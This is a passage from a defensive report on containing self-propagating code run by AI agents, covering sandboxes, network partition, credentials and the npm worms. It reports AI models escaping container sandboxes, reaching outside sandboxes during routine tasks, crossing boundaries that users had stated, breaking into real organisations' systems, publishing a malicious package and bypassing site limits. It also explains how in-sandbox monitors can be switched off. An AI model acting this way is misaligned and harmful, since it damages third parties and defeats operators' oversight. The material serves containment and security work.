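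The same book recommends making the sandbox's system files read-only so that code cannot add itself to the programs that run at startup. Operators should also leave out any writable storage that outlasts the task, and the scheduler unless the task needs one. A script in such a sandbox can still loop, but it has no way to restart after something stops it.

A time limit restricts how long the agent's loop can run. When time is up, the controller ends the entire sandbox, including any background programs the agent left running. Trail of Bits recommends limiting agents' time because the model in its test worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, abandoning approaches that failed and trying others. But shortening a run helps less than one might expect. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that success rose roughly with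 the logarithm of the amount of text a model could process. On that pattern, cutting the text budget to a tenth lowers the success rate by a fixed number of percentage points, not by nine-tenths. Many of the paper's runs also cost only about a dollar, which makes repeated attempts affordable, and an operator who restarts a failed task 50 times gives the agent 50 chances to escape.

After each task, the controller should delete the sandbox and create the next one from a clean image. This used to be slow enough to discourage people, but Rashidi's survey includes a system that saves and restores an agent's environment in a few milliseconds by recording only what changed. Neither deleting the sandbox nor restoring an earlier state removes copies on other machines, and restoring a state that already contains the unwanted script brings the script back.

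All of these limits depend on a controller that the agent's code cannot reach. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained full control inside its virtual machine, so Anthropic keeps the other four simple. The agent should also not be allowed to create sandboxes. Otherwise, it can start copies of itself in new ones, each with a full allowance of processes and time, and the cluster software will keep them running, as it may have done with the restarting pods at Hugging Face.

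### What survives a reset

Useful agents need to keep some of their work, and anything they keep can carry code into a later session. The most obvious place for this is the workspace. Even when Cowork's virtual machine is new, the user's folder still contains whatever the agent left there. A saved script runs only if something starts it, such as a build tool, a project setting that launches a program when the project is opened, or the agent when it decides that the script looks useful. The repaired version of Claude Code asks the user to trust a project before reading its settings, but users opening their own projects have little reason to refuse.

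An agent's memory is harder to clean because it may contain no program. Anthropic lists product memory, instruction files and the saved state of scheduled agents among the things an agent reloads every time it starts. A note there that the job needs a certain background script could lead the agent to rewrite the script after someone has deleted it. An agent that had struggled to keep a service running might write such a note in good faith, to record its solution.

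Code can also spread between sandboxes through shared volumes, which are folders that several sandboxes can open. One sandbox writes a file and another runs it, and network rules don't stop this because the file never crosses the network. Giving each sandbox read-only access to its inputs and a private folder for its results prevents most of this spread, but a person or a program still has to inspect the results before another sandbox uses them.

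Some of the persistent changes an agent makes are in services outside the operator's machines. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated office software, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a one-time clean-up and created more than 23 permanent email filters. Deleting the agent's sandbox would have left every filter in place. A reset therefore has to include the workspace, the memory, shared folders and any settings the agent changed in other services, preferably by restoring versions from before the problem began.

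### How often models leave sandboxes

Researchers have tested whether models can escape a sandbox when told to, and whether they leave one without being asked. Marchand and colleagues told models to escape from 18 container setups, each with a known weakness, and ran each model five times per setup. Among models released in 2025, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The paper reports both 49% and 56% for Claude Opus 4.5. On setups of medium difficulty, the best models succeeded 40% of the time, and no model escaped the hardest.

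*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported those results in March 2026, and they were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, escaped from every setup at least once. It failed 14 times in what should have been 90 runs, which implies a success rate of about 84%. Its budget was 40 times the earlier models' budget, so some of the improvement came from being able to keep trying for longer. The researchers had built in every weakness, and nobody was watching for an attack, so these rates don't apply to a well-maintained container. Still, the easy setups had careless settings of a kind common in developers' own tools. According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre regards a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it to restrict the code further.

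An agent's inclination to leave its sandbox matters more when the agent has an ordinary job. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they misused what they found much less often than earlier models did. Measures such as explaining the sandbox's rules and giving the model a way to report a weakness cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. A 96% cut would still leave about one case in 100, which is too many for an operator who runs thousands of tasks in sandboxes with the same gap.

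*ScopeBench* (2026) put eight models in security exercises where the only route to the goal crossed a boundary that the user had stated. An estimated 13–66% of runs crossed it. These runs disobeyed an instruction rather than escaping a sandbox, but the result suggests that a written rule alone will often fail when the task can't be done without breaking it. In the 7,224 runs of *ClawsBench*, agents based on all six models probed the test system around them, for example by looking for local services. Agents have innocent reasons to explore their environment, and doing so doesn't mean they have escaped it, but whoever configures a sandbox should expect agents to find careless settings.

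Testing records show much lower rates of serious incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained access to other people's systems. That is about one run in 23,500. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four incidents, someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. A separate review of recent tests inside Anthropic's own sandbox software also found no breakouts, but it did find incorrect settings that models had used.

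These studies used different models, tasks and sandboxes, so an operator cannot estimate the risk of escape by multiplying the chance that an agent tries by the chance that it succeeds. They agree that an agent is more likely to escape through a gap left in the configuration than through a flaw it had to discover, so checking the configuration before each run probably helps more than moving up one row in the table.

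### When isolation hides the agent

Companies often install software on every computer to watch for suspicious programs and report them immediately. This software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. This delay is a serious problem with self-propagating code, because a team that learns about a worm from the previous day's logs may no longer have time to contain it.

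Security software placed inside the sandbox could see what the agent does, but an agent with full control there could switch the software off or change what it reports. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits of recent incidents found agents doing both. Its prototype runs the agent in one virtual machine and a controller in another, and uses processor features to isolate them from each other and from the host. Every file and network request from the agent has to pass through the controller, which checks it against the user's rules and records it. Even an agent that has taken over its own virtual machine cannot alter the record.

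The prototype slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but it cut the data transfer rate between the two machines by 51–70%. Abdollahi and colleagues measured this on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. They expect little effect on typical agent tasks, since agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond. The controller doesn't monitor everything the code computes, and it can't determine whether a permitted action is harmful.

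A record at the sandbox boundary is more useful for detecting spread between machines than one inside, because a copy has to cross the boundary to infect anything else. Copies that stay inside are harder to see, but they can do little except use up their resource allowance, which the host can measure from outside. Crashes are also a useful signal. In the container tests, all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a sandbox that had stopped responding, usually because an attempted escape had broken it. An operator whose system replaces crashed sandboxes without reporting the crashes would miss those attempts and give the agent another try.

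Deleting a sandbox can also destroy evidence. If a sandbox crashes or trips an alert, the controller should save a copy of its disk and memory before deleting the sandbox, and keep that copy disconnected. Companies whose rules require live monitoring can also run a monitor inside the sandbox, provided they don't treat a lack of alerts as proof that the code is harmless.

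## Restricting the network an agent can reach

Copies that spread to another machine usually travel over a connection that somebody allowed. Fred Cohen, who did much of the early research on computer viruses, studied how far code can spread through permitted access alone. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984) describes his experiments, which he ran with the system administrators' consent. He avoided relying on software flaws so that any spread would result from the access rules themselves.

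### Cohen's partition result

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) starts from three facts about ordinary systems: users can share information, they can pass on what they receive, and a computer can run any information as a program. If A shares with B, and B shares with C, something from A can reach C even if A and C have no direct contact. A virus can therefore reach everyone at the end of any chain of sharing that starts with the first infected user, a group mathematicians call the transitive closure.

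Changing any one of the three facts would limit the virus. For example, a mail system that can only display text can't catch a virus from a message. Agents have largely lost this protection, because an agent with a shell may read the same message and follow instructions in it.

Cohen also considered limiting how far information may travel. In one scheme, the system counts how many times users have shared each item and blocks any item whose count exceeds a threshold. A program's output gets the highest count among its inputs, so a virus can't lower its count by copying itself. But a threshold that stopped agent B from running a script that agent A had left on a shared service would also stop B from installing a useful package that a software developer had put there. Cohen found such schemes promising, but concluded that imprecise versions make a system less and less usable over time.

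Partition is the only firm limit on the spread of an infection that still lets people run whatever programs they like. It divides a system into groups with no flow of information between them, so an infection may take over its own group but cannot leave it. Cohen compared this to giving each group its own computer. He considered isolation the only provably safe policy at the time, though unacceptable for people who want to benefit from the work of others.

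### Finding the indirect paths

An operator can use this result to check a planned deployment. The operator draws a point for every agent, service, shared folder and server, then draws an arrow from X to Y wherever X can write something that Y reads or runs. Code from X could reach any point reachable by following arrows from X. A short program can trace these paths through thousands of points, so the difficult part is making sure that no arrows are missing.

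Suppose agents A and B run on separate machines, and a firewall blocks all traffic between them. Both can upload to a service S and download software from it. A production server P runs B's finished code. Code from A can therefore reach P along the path A→S→B→P, which the firewall does not block.

| Arrangement | Code from A can reach | Code from B can reach | Code planted in the service can reach |
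|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service, uploads allowed | S, B, P | S, A, P | A, B, P |
| Shared service, downloads only | Nothing | P | A, B, P |
| A separate copy of the service for each agent | Its own copy | Its own copy, P | A alone, or B and P |

Making the service read-only separates the agents from each other, but it doesn't protect them from a bad file that someone else puts there. Separate copies limit that damage too, as long as the copies don't update each other.

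If agents can both read from and write to a shared service, each agent has an indirect path to every other. For $n$ agents, $2n$ read and write connections create $n(n-1)$ of these paths, so 30 agents with 60 connections have 870 paths. OpenAI's shared package service connected its supposedly separate agents in this way.

A diagram based on permissions understates what an agent can reach if its code can exploit flaws, because each successful attack adds an arrow. Operators should therefore draw a second version that assumes the agent has taken full control of every service it can contact, with arrows from each service to everything that service can connect to. If this version shows a path to the internet or to production servers, containment depends on the service on that path having no exploitable flaws.

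### A flat network and a crossed air gap

In June 2017, the NotPetya worm spread from a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software into the networks of companies around the world. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, but it also reused login details from infected machines, so it could take over patched machines as well. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. In a flat network, one infected computer can connect directly to all the others.

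Partition helps most when the groups are of similar size. Suppose a worm starts on a random machine and takes over its whole group. If the groups have sizes $n_1, n_2, \ldots$ and there are $N$ machines in all, the average number infected is

$$\frac{n_1^2+n_2^2+\cdots}{N}.$$

Suppose a worm starts on a random machine and infects every machine in its group but can't reach other groups. If 1,000 machines are split into 20 groups of 50, it infects 50 machines. If they are split into one group of 525 and 19 groups of 25, it infects about 288 on average, because it is more likely to start in the large group and infects more machines there. A company that separates a few small systems and leaves everything else in one large office network therefore gets much less protection than it would from the same number of equal groups.

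Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. No network connected the plant's control systems to the internet, but the worm could cross this air gap on removable drives that people carried between computers. Cohen had deliberately left hidden paths out of the analysis, and noted that people most often ignored the one through the user.

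People also create routes between agents when they copy results from a sandbox to a laptop, move files from one project to another, or paste in prompts from colleagues. A firewall can't block these routes. The most practical control is a single checkpoint for files leaving an isolated environment that allows only the file types the job needs.

### Enforcing the boundary

Starting with no connections and adding what a task needs is safer than starting with an open network and blocking known dangers, because a forgotten entry causes a failed download, which somebody will notice, instead of an open path that may go unnoticed. Anthropic now asks organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to work this way. Its default allows the test environment a single outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and keeps the keys for that service outside the environment. If the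 harness runs outside the sandbox, as it does in Claude Cowork, the code inside doesn't need even that connection. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

Each task should have its own network, which the controller deletes when the task ends. Otherwise, unrelated tasks may be able to exchange files or attack each other's machines. Separate networks still fail to isolate tasks if one agent or server belongs to several of them at once. Cohen pointed out this weakness in military systems that divided information into compartments but let a user enter several at once. An agent that works on two projects in one session creates the same weakness, and so does a management server that collects files from every network and runs them.

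The rules have to be outside the agent's machine, as the filters around the Toronto worm were. A second layer protects against mistakes in the first, but it helps much less if the same mistake can open both. Suppose each layer is wrongly open on 1% of days. If the mistakes are unrelated, both layers are open on one day in 10,000. If one mistake in ten affects both, perhaps because the same file configures them, both are open on roughly one day in 900. The layers should use different software and separate settings, and ideally different people should be able to change each one.

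Someone also has to check that the boundary works. The simplest way is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

### What an allowlist permits

Most agents need some network connections, and an allowlist limits them to approved sites. Anthropic concluded that approving a site grants access to every function the site offers, after someone outside the company reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service for handling requests to its models, because the product can't work without it. According to the report, a malicious file in the user's folder could cause Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed this because it checked only the traffic's destination, which was approved.

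Those functions can also connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. If two sandboxes allowlist the same site, and code in one can leave a file there for the other to download, the site is a shared service like S in the example above. Before approving a site, an operator should find out whether visitors can upload files, post messages, run code or make the site contact other addresses for them. The rule should then permit only the functions the task needs, and only through the operator's own account.

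Anthropic's repair follows this advice. A new filter inside the virtual machine accepts requests to the company's service only if they carry the token issued to that machine, and blocks requests that would make the service fetch material from elsewhere. It runs there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the filter. A filter on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine would be harder for that code to reach and could, in principle, also identify where a request came from.

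In another case of data leaving through an unblocked connection, Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, so better judgement by the model seems unlikely to have been a dependable defence. Only limits in the environment would have reliably prevented the leak. The Cowork flaw is a good reason to restrict file access as well as outgoing traffic, since an egress control might have allowed a transfer to an approved site.

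The exercise also accidentally created an indirect path for the attack. When staff shared the successful prompt on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat system, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the discussion could have delivered the attack to them. The team added a distinctive marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Hacking tests with a live connection

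Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests. Neither company realised this until July, although the earliest incident was in April.

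In four of the runs, Claude was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not set out to attack. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

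None of the models tried to copy itself, but self-propagating code could have used the same connections. As the PyPI case shows, an agent that can upload packages to a public registry can indirectly reach machines the operator has never heard of, because anyone can install those packages. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The low rate of six runs in 141,006 is weak evidence of what a connected agent would do, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of Anthropic's hacking tests are not connected. The UK's AI Security Institute provided better evidence when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects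 on real people and organisations. That is 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The test also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, so ordinary agents should exceed their intended scope much less often.

Anthropic at first considered its own three incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew part of that explanation because the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar also treats the incidents mainly as a containment failure, and advises operators to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until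 they have proved that their containment prevents it.

This advice is sensible regardless of why the models behaved as they did. McKerchar was also encouraged that the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but the stop now looks more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now advises testers to write such limits as instructions, telling the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none. That should help, but an instruction doesn't block the model's access to the network.

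### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Agents can also cause trouble online outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

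Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). In August, the company had made offline testing the default only for hacking evaluations. The October cases are a good argument for going further, because a tool intended for reading web pages gave the agent more freedom than its designers planned. A filter that permits only page retrieval and checks the final destination of each link would probably have prevented some of these cases. But the filter's designers would have to anticipate what every website does with a request, which is unnecessary if the connection is blocked.

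### What agents lose without a network

A coding agent may need current documentation and new software packages, and a research agent may be almost useless offline. Safety tests may also need internet access, since a model that performs poorly only because it is offline could seem safer than it is. A source told Axios for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that testers had internet access to get a realistic picture of what the models could do. The UK institute used to provide internet access as standard in its hacking tests but no longer does. Anthropic still allows some tests with internet access, and says it will first work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

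Removing network access can also make an agent more likely to try to escape its restrictions. An offline agent can't complete a task that needs something from the internet, and agents have most often looked for ways around restrictions when their tasks were blocked. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. Companies should likewise make sure that ordinary tasks can be completed offline, by supplying the files and software they require.

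Many tasks need information from the internet but don't need to send anything back. An operator can divide such a task between two agents. The first can read the web but has no credentials, private files or access to internal systems. It puts what it finds in a folder that the second agent can read but not change. The second agent writes and runs the code with no network connection. Harmful instructions on a web page could still reach the second agent through the folder, but any code it wrote in response would have no network connection to spread through. This is slower because the second agent has to ask the operator for another search whenever something is missing.

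For agents that write and run code unattended, restricting network access is usually worth the delay it causes. Some jobs, such as booking travel or filling in forms, require live access to other people's websites. Agents doing these jobs rarely need a shell, so an operator can leave the network connected and remove the shell instead.

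## Limiting credentials and access to package registries

Blocking unapproved connections does little to stop code that holds a valid credential for an approved service. The service accepts the code's requests as if they came from the credential's owner, so the code can spread without exploiting any flaw. Coding agents work on developers' laptops and on build servers, which automatically test and package software. These machines may hold keys to source code, cloud services and production systems, and sometimes credentials for publishing software under the company's name. Since September 2025, a family of worms called Shai-Hulud has used such credentials to spread through npm, the largest public registry of software packages.

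### The Shai-Hulud worms

Most JavaScript projects install packages from npm, a registry that GitHub runs. Those packages install others, so one bad release can reach developers who have never heard of the package. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the first worm searched infected machines for credentials and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as the affected developer and published infected versions of that developer's other packages.

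GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025, a day before the security company Socket disclosed it. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that matched the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. A second wave arrived ten weeks later, although GitHub had thought its response averted an endless stream of attacks.

In that wave, the worm ran before a package had finished installing. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted over 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories across about 350 users. The worm created repositories to hold stolen credentials, so this figure does not show how many projects were infected. Datadog Security Labs estimated that the worm had taken data from at least 500 users in 150 organisations.

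InfoQ (2026) reports that in May 2026 a variant took six minutes to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. Another variant, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, traces it to the stolen account of a developer who maintained keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. ChainDrop spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours.

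The published totals for ChainDrop vary widely. Microsoft counted more than 400 packages, while CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* also gives the security company Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,380 versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives over 1,300 versions. Researchers were counting while the worm was still spreading, which probably explains much of the difference. The two billion monthly downloads in many reports measure how popular the packages normally are, and nobody has published the number of infected machines.

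Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such outbreaks have become ordinary. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September Aikido found an already documented version of the Shai-Hulud worm in four new npm releases. Blocking known malware evidently did not keep this version out.

### Minutes to spread and hours to notice

Postman, which makes tools for software developers, published an unusually precise timeline of its November 2025 infection. According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, an automated build installed an infected package about five hours after attackers had compromised the package. The build had access to a token that could publish Postman's own packages, and within 15 minutes the worm had used it to publish three infected versions of each of 17 packages.

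Staff noticed about three hours after the build and revoked the token 27 minutes later, but the worm had long since finished publishing. Removing the packages took longer because other packages depended on four of them, and only npm's staff could take those four down. Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but the timeline shows almost eleven hours between the build and the last removal. At another company, PostHog, users could install infected packages for more than five hours, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. TanStack learned of its infection from outside researchers.

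GitHub says that developers publish over 30,000 packages to npm a day, hundreds of which contain malicious code. Wrongly blocking even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily, so npm can't delete everything that looks suspicious. GitHub says a person confirms each detection before npm acts.

Package counts are also a poor measure of how fast such a worm spreads, since one stolen token produced 17 infected packages at Postman. It is more useful to count new thefts of publishing credentials. If $h$ new machines install the infected packages per hour, the packages stay available for $T$ hours, and a fraction $f$ of the machines hold a credential that can publish other packages, one theft leads to

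$$R=hTf$$

more. With 1,000 installations an hour, five hours of exposure and one usable credential per 1,000 machines, $R$ is 5. If three-quarters of users waited before installing new versions, it would fall to 1.25. If three-quarters of the remaining credentials also could not publish without a person's approval, it would fall to about 0.3 and the outbreak would die out. These numbers are invented, but they show how two measures that would each fail alone can stop a worm together.

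### The part that AI tools played

The evidence that AI helped to create these worms is thin. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that a language model had helped to write a script in the September 2025 worm because the script contained comments and emojis, but people write those too. Unit 42 also points to firmer evidence of AI use in a different, earlier attack on the software tool Nx, in which the attackers used AI command-line tools to look for information on victims' machines.

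In ChainDrop, the worm could start running through AI tools. Microsoft found that the worm could use a stolen credential to add files to the settings of Claude and Visual Studio Code, a code editor, in repositories the credential could change. According to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the worm could then start when a developer or an AI coding agent opened a copy of the repository. An agent sent to investigate an infected project could therefore infect its own machine without installing anything.

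A script that an agent wrote could spread as these worms did if the agent's machine held a publishing credential. None of these accounts describes an agent releasing or directing a worm.

### What the registry changed

GitHub announced in September 2025 that it would restrict npm publishing to three methods. Developers could publish from their own computers with two-factor authentication, use tokens that expire after seven days, or use trusted publishing. In trusted publishing, the registry recognises a project's build system and gives it a temporary credential for each release, which leaves no permanent token to steal. GitHub had introduced trusted publishing on npm that July and planned to let adoption grow naturally, but after the first worm it decided that attackers would not wait for gradual adoption.

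Since May 2026, GitHub has also let projects hold each new version of a package until a person approves it. Version 12 of npm's software, which GitHub announced in June, does not run packages' installation scripts unless the user allows them. Since July, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes.

ChainDrop spread in August despite these measures, partly because approval before publishing was optional and users had to install version 12 to benefit. Microsoft was still advising them to upgrade during the outbreak. Trusted publishing also doesn't protect users when attackers control the source code. Aikido found that the attackers had put malicious files directly into keyv's source and let the project's own build system publish them with a valid signature, which correctly showed where the package came from.

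### Approving and delaying releases

Requiring a person's approval would have interrupted the Postman infection when the worm tried to publish its copies. The 17 packages that the worm hijacked lacked a setting that requires a second proof of identity and refuses tokens. The stolen token also covered other packages, which this setting apparently protected.

People may approve releases as carelessly as they approved Claude Code's permission requests. But releases are much rarer than shell commands, and a maintainer asked to approve a release that nobody planned has good reason to refuse without reading any code. An agent can still prepare a release, as long as it can't access the device used to approve it.

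Waiting before installing a new version of a package protects the companies that use it. Postman's build installed a package that attackers had compromised five hours earlier, so a one-day delay would have prevented the infection. Security companies and the registry examine new packages without waiting for victims, so bad versions can still be found even if everyone waits and fewer people run them and notice their effects. The harder problem is that urgent security fixes need an exception, which someone has to check.

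Dependabot's delay covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. Agents often install packages on their own during a task, so the delay has to apply to every installation. Microsoft recommends a setting in npm's software that does this. It is safer to enforce the delay on a mirror, an internal copy of the registry that agents download packages from, because an agent can't change the mirror's settings.

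Agents should not be able to write to the mirror either. A read-only mirror keeps them from passing code to one another through it, but code with a publishing credential could still publish directly to the public registry, so the network rules have to block that route. Mirrors can also keep infected packages after npm has deleted them. CISA advised companies to search their stored packages for infected versions. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases from the security company Sygnia in which victims internally used infected packages they had published, so a rebuilt system could start the infection again.

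### Separate identities and secrets outside the sandbox

An agent that works under a person's account can do whatever that person can, and so can any code that steals the account's credentials. Trigger.dev, a software company, found that an attacker had used stolen credentials to watch one of its engineers at work in November 2025, then spent ten minutes attacking the company's repositories. If each agent has its own identity, the operator can grant it fewer rights than its user has and can see in the logs which agent did what.

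Anthropic has not settled whether agents should have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suggests a mixture. For containment, it would be sensible to give the agent a separate identity whose rights can never exceed the user's. Claude Cowork is close to this. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a more limited token for each session. That token can be revoked without affecting the user's access.

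Short-lived tokens give limited protection during an outbreak. A seven-day token stolen at a random moment has only a 0.15% chance of expiring within the 15 minutes that the worm needed at Postman. For a one-hour token, the chance is 25%. Expiry is much more useful afterwards. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can keep stolen tokens and start a new outbreak weeks or months later, by which time a seven-day token would have expired. During an outbreak, a token's scope (what it allows its holder to do) matters more than its lifetime. For example, a build that only tests code does not need a token that can publish it.

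A secret broker goes further by never giving the agent the secret. The agent sends the broker a request without the secret. The broker checks which agent sent the request and whether that agent may make it, adds the secret, forwards the request and returns only the answer. Code in the sandbox can still misuse the broker while the sandbox is running, so the broker should permit only a few specific actions and hold any request to publish until a person approves it.

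A broker does not help if the agent can find the same secret elsewhere. For example, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project, so the operator has to move stored passwords and keys off the machine or block the agent's access to them.

### One token or two hundred

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each working on its own code repository. The company could give each agent a token that opens only that agent's repository, or it could give them all one token that opens every repository, much as many of OpenAI's workloads shared a credential.

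| Arrangement | Repositories exposed by one theft | Agents interrupted by revocation |
|---|---|---|
| One shared token | 200 | 200 |
| 200 separate tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 200 separate tokens, all readable from one server that a thief enters | 200 | 200 |

Theft is equally likely with shared or separate tokens. If each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance per month of having its token stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% either way. But the shared token exposes an average of 36 repositories a month ($200\times0.18$), compared with 0.2 for separate tokens.

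With the shared token, a self-propagating script in one repository could copy itself into the other 199, and each copy would spread further if the agent there ran it. Separate tokens would prevent the script from writing to any other repository, but it could still spread if other projects automatically used code from the infected one. A script in a widely used internal library might reach most of the 200 repositories that way. Such libraries therefore need the same approvals and delays as public packages.

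When 200 agents share a registry token, revoking it stops all of them, even if only one caused the problem. Staff who suspect the token was stolen will probably hesitate to revoke it without proof, and the logs may not show which agent's machine to examine. Giving each agent its own token lets staff revoke one on suspicion alone, because doing so interrupts only that agent.

ChainDrop adds another reason to avoid shared tokens. Marinho (2026) warns in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that on some infected machines, the malware checks whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If the token has stopped working, the malware runs a command from the attacker. The command is unknown but might destroy data. In 2025, CISA had advised replacing all developer credentials immediately. Marinho recommends first disconnecting the machine from the network, then saving evidence and cleaning the machine before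 revoking credentials.

An attacker who already has a copy of the token can keep using it while staff disconnect and clean the infected machine. By Marinho's reasoning, the trap cannot go off on a disconnected machine, so if the token is still in use elsewhere, it seems better to revoke it as soon as every machine that might be infected is offline. Staff might have to disconnect 200 sandboxes if they share a token, but perhaps only one if each has its own.

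### Administrative burden and brokers as targets

Software can manage separate credentials for each agent, which answers the usual objection that they take too much work. If 200 agents run around the clock with one-hour tokens, they need 4,800 tokens a day. That is too many to issue by hand, but software can issue a token when a task starts and let it expire automatically. People still have to decide what access each agent needs, though most of this work comes at the beginning. Changing an existing system is harder. Postman was in the final stages of preparing to introduce trusted publishing when the worm arrived, and GitHub has promised tools to help organisations convert hundreds of packages at once.

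A company that doesn't limit its credentials may have more work to do after an attack, because it is much easier to establish what somebody did with a stolen credential if the credential could do very little. The May 2026 attack hit Grafana Labs on the 11th, and outside investigators hired by the company started searching its logs on 1 June. They found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the software the company delivers to users.

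Brokers are a harder case because they put many secrets in one place. ChainDrop used stolen identities to log in to secret stores and copy whatever those identities could read. This is a strong argument against a store that gives secrets to any program with the right login, but a broker that uses a secret on the agent's behalf never returns it. A thief who stole an agent's identity could make that agent's permitted requests until the operator revoked the identity.

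Someone who takes over the broker gets everything it holds. Someone who steals its signing key could also issue new tokens, as agents did at OpenAI. The broker should therefore run on its own machine, do very little and never run agent-written code. Anthropic's experience with its network filter suggests using established software for the broker where possible. A company can also divide the risk among several brokers. If four brokers each served 50 of the 200 agents and shared no keys, taking over one would expose 50 repositories. That is still far worse than losing one agent's token, but without brokers the secrets would be on 200 machines that run unreviewed code.

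## Detecting a spread and shutting it down

Code that gets past the limits on networks and credentials keeps spreading until something detects and stops it. The fastest worms spread too quickly for people to do either, so researchers in the early 2000s built automatic defences.

### Automatic brakes

An infected machine usually contacts new machines much faster than a healthy one. In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson proposed limiting the rate of connections to new machines. Twycross and Williamson then built the limiter and tested it on live worms at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, as described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003).

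The throttle stores the last five addresses a machine contacted and lets the machine connect to those freely. Connections to other addresses wait in a queue, and the throttle releases one per second. Once 100 are waiting, it blocks every further attempt. A false alarm therefore usually delays a connection briefly rather than preventing it.

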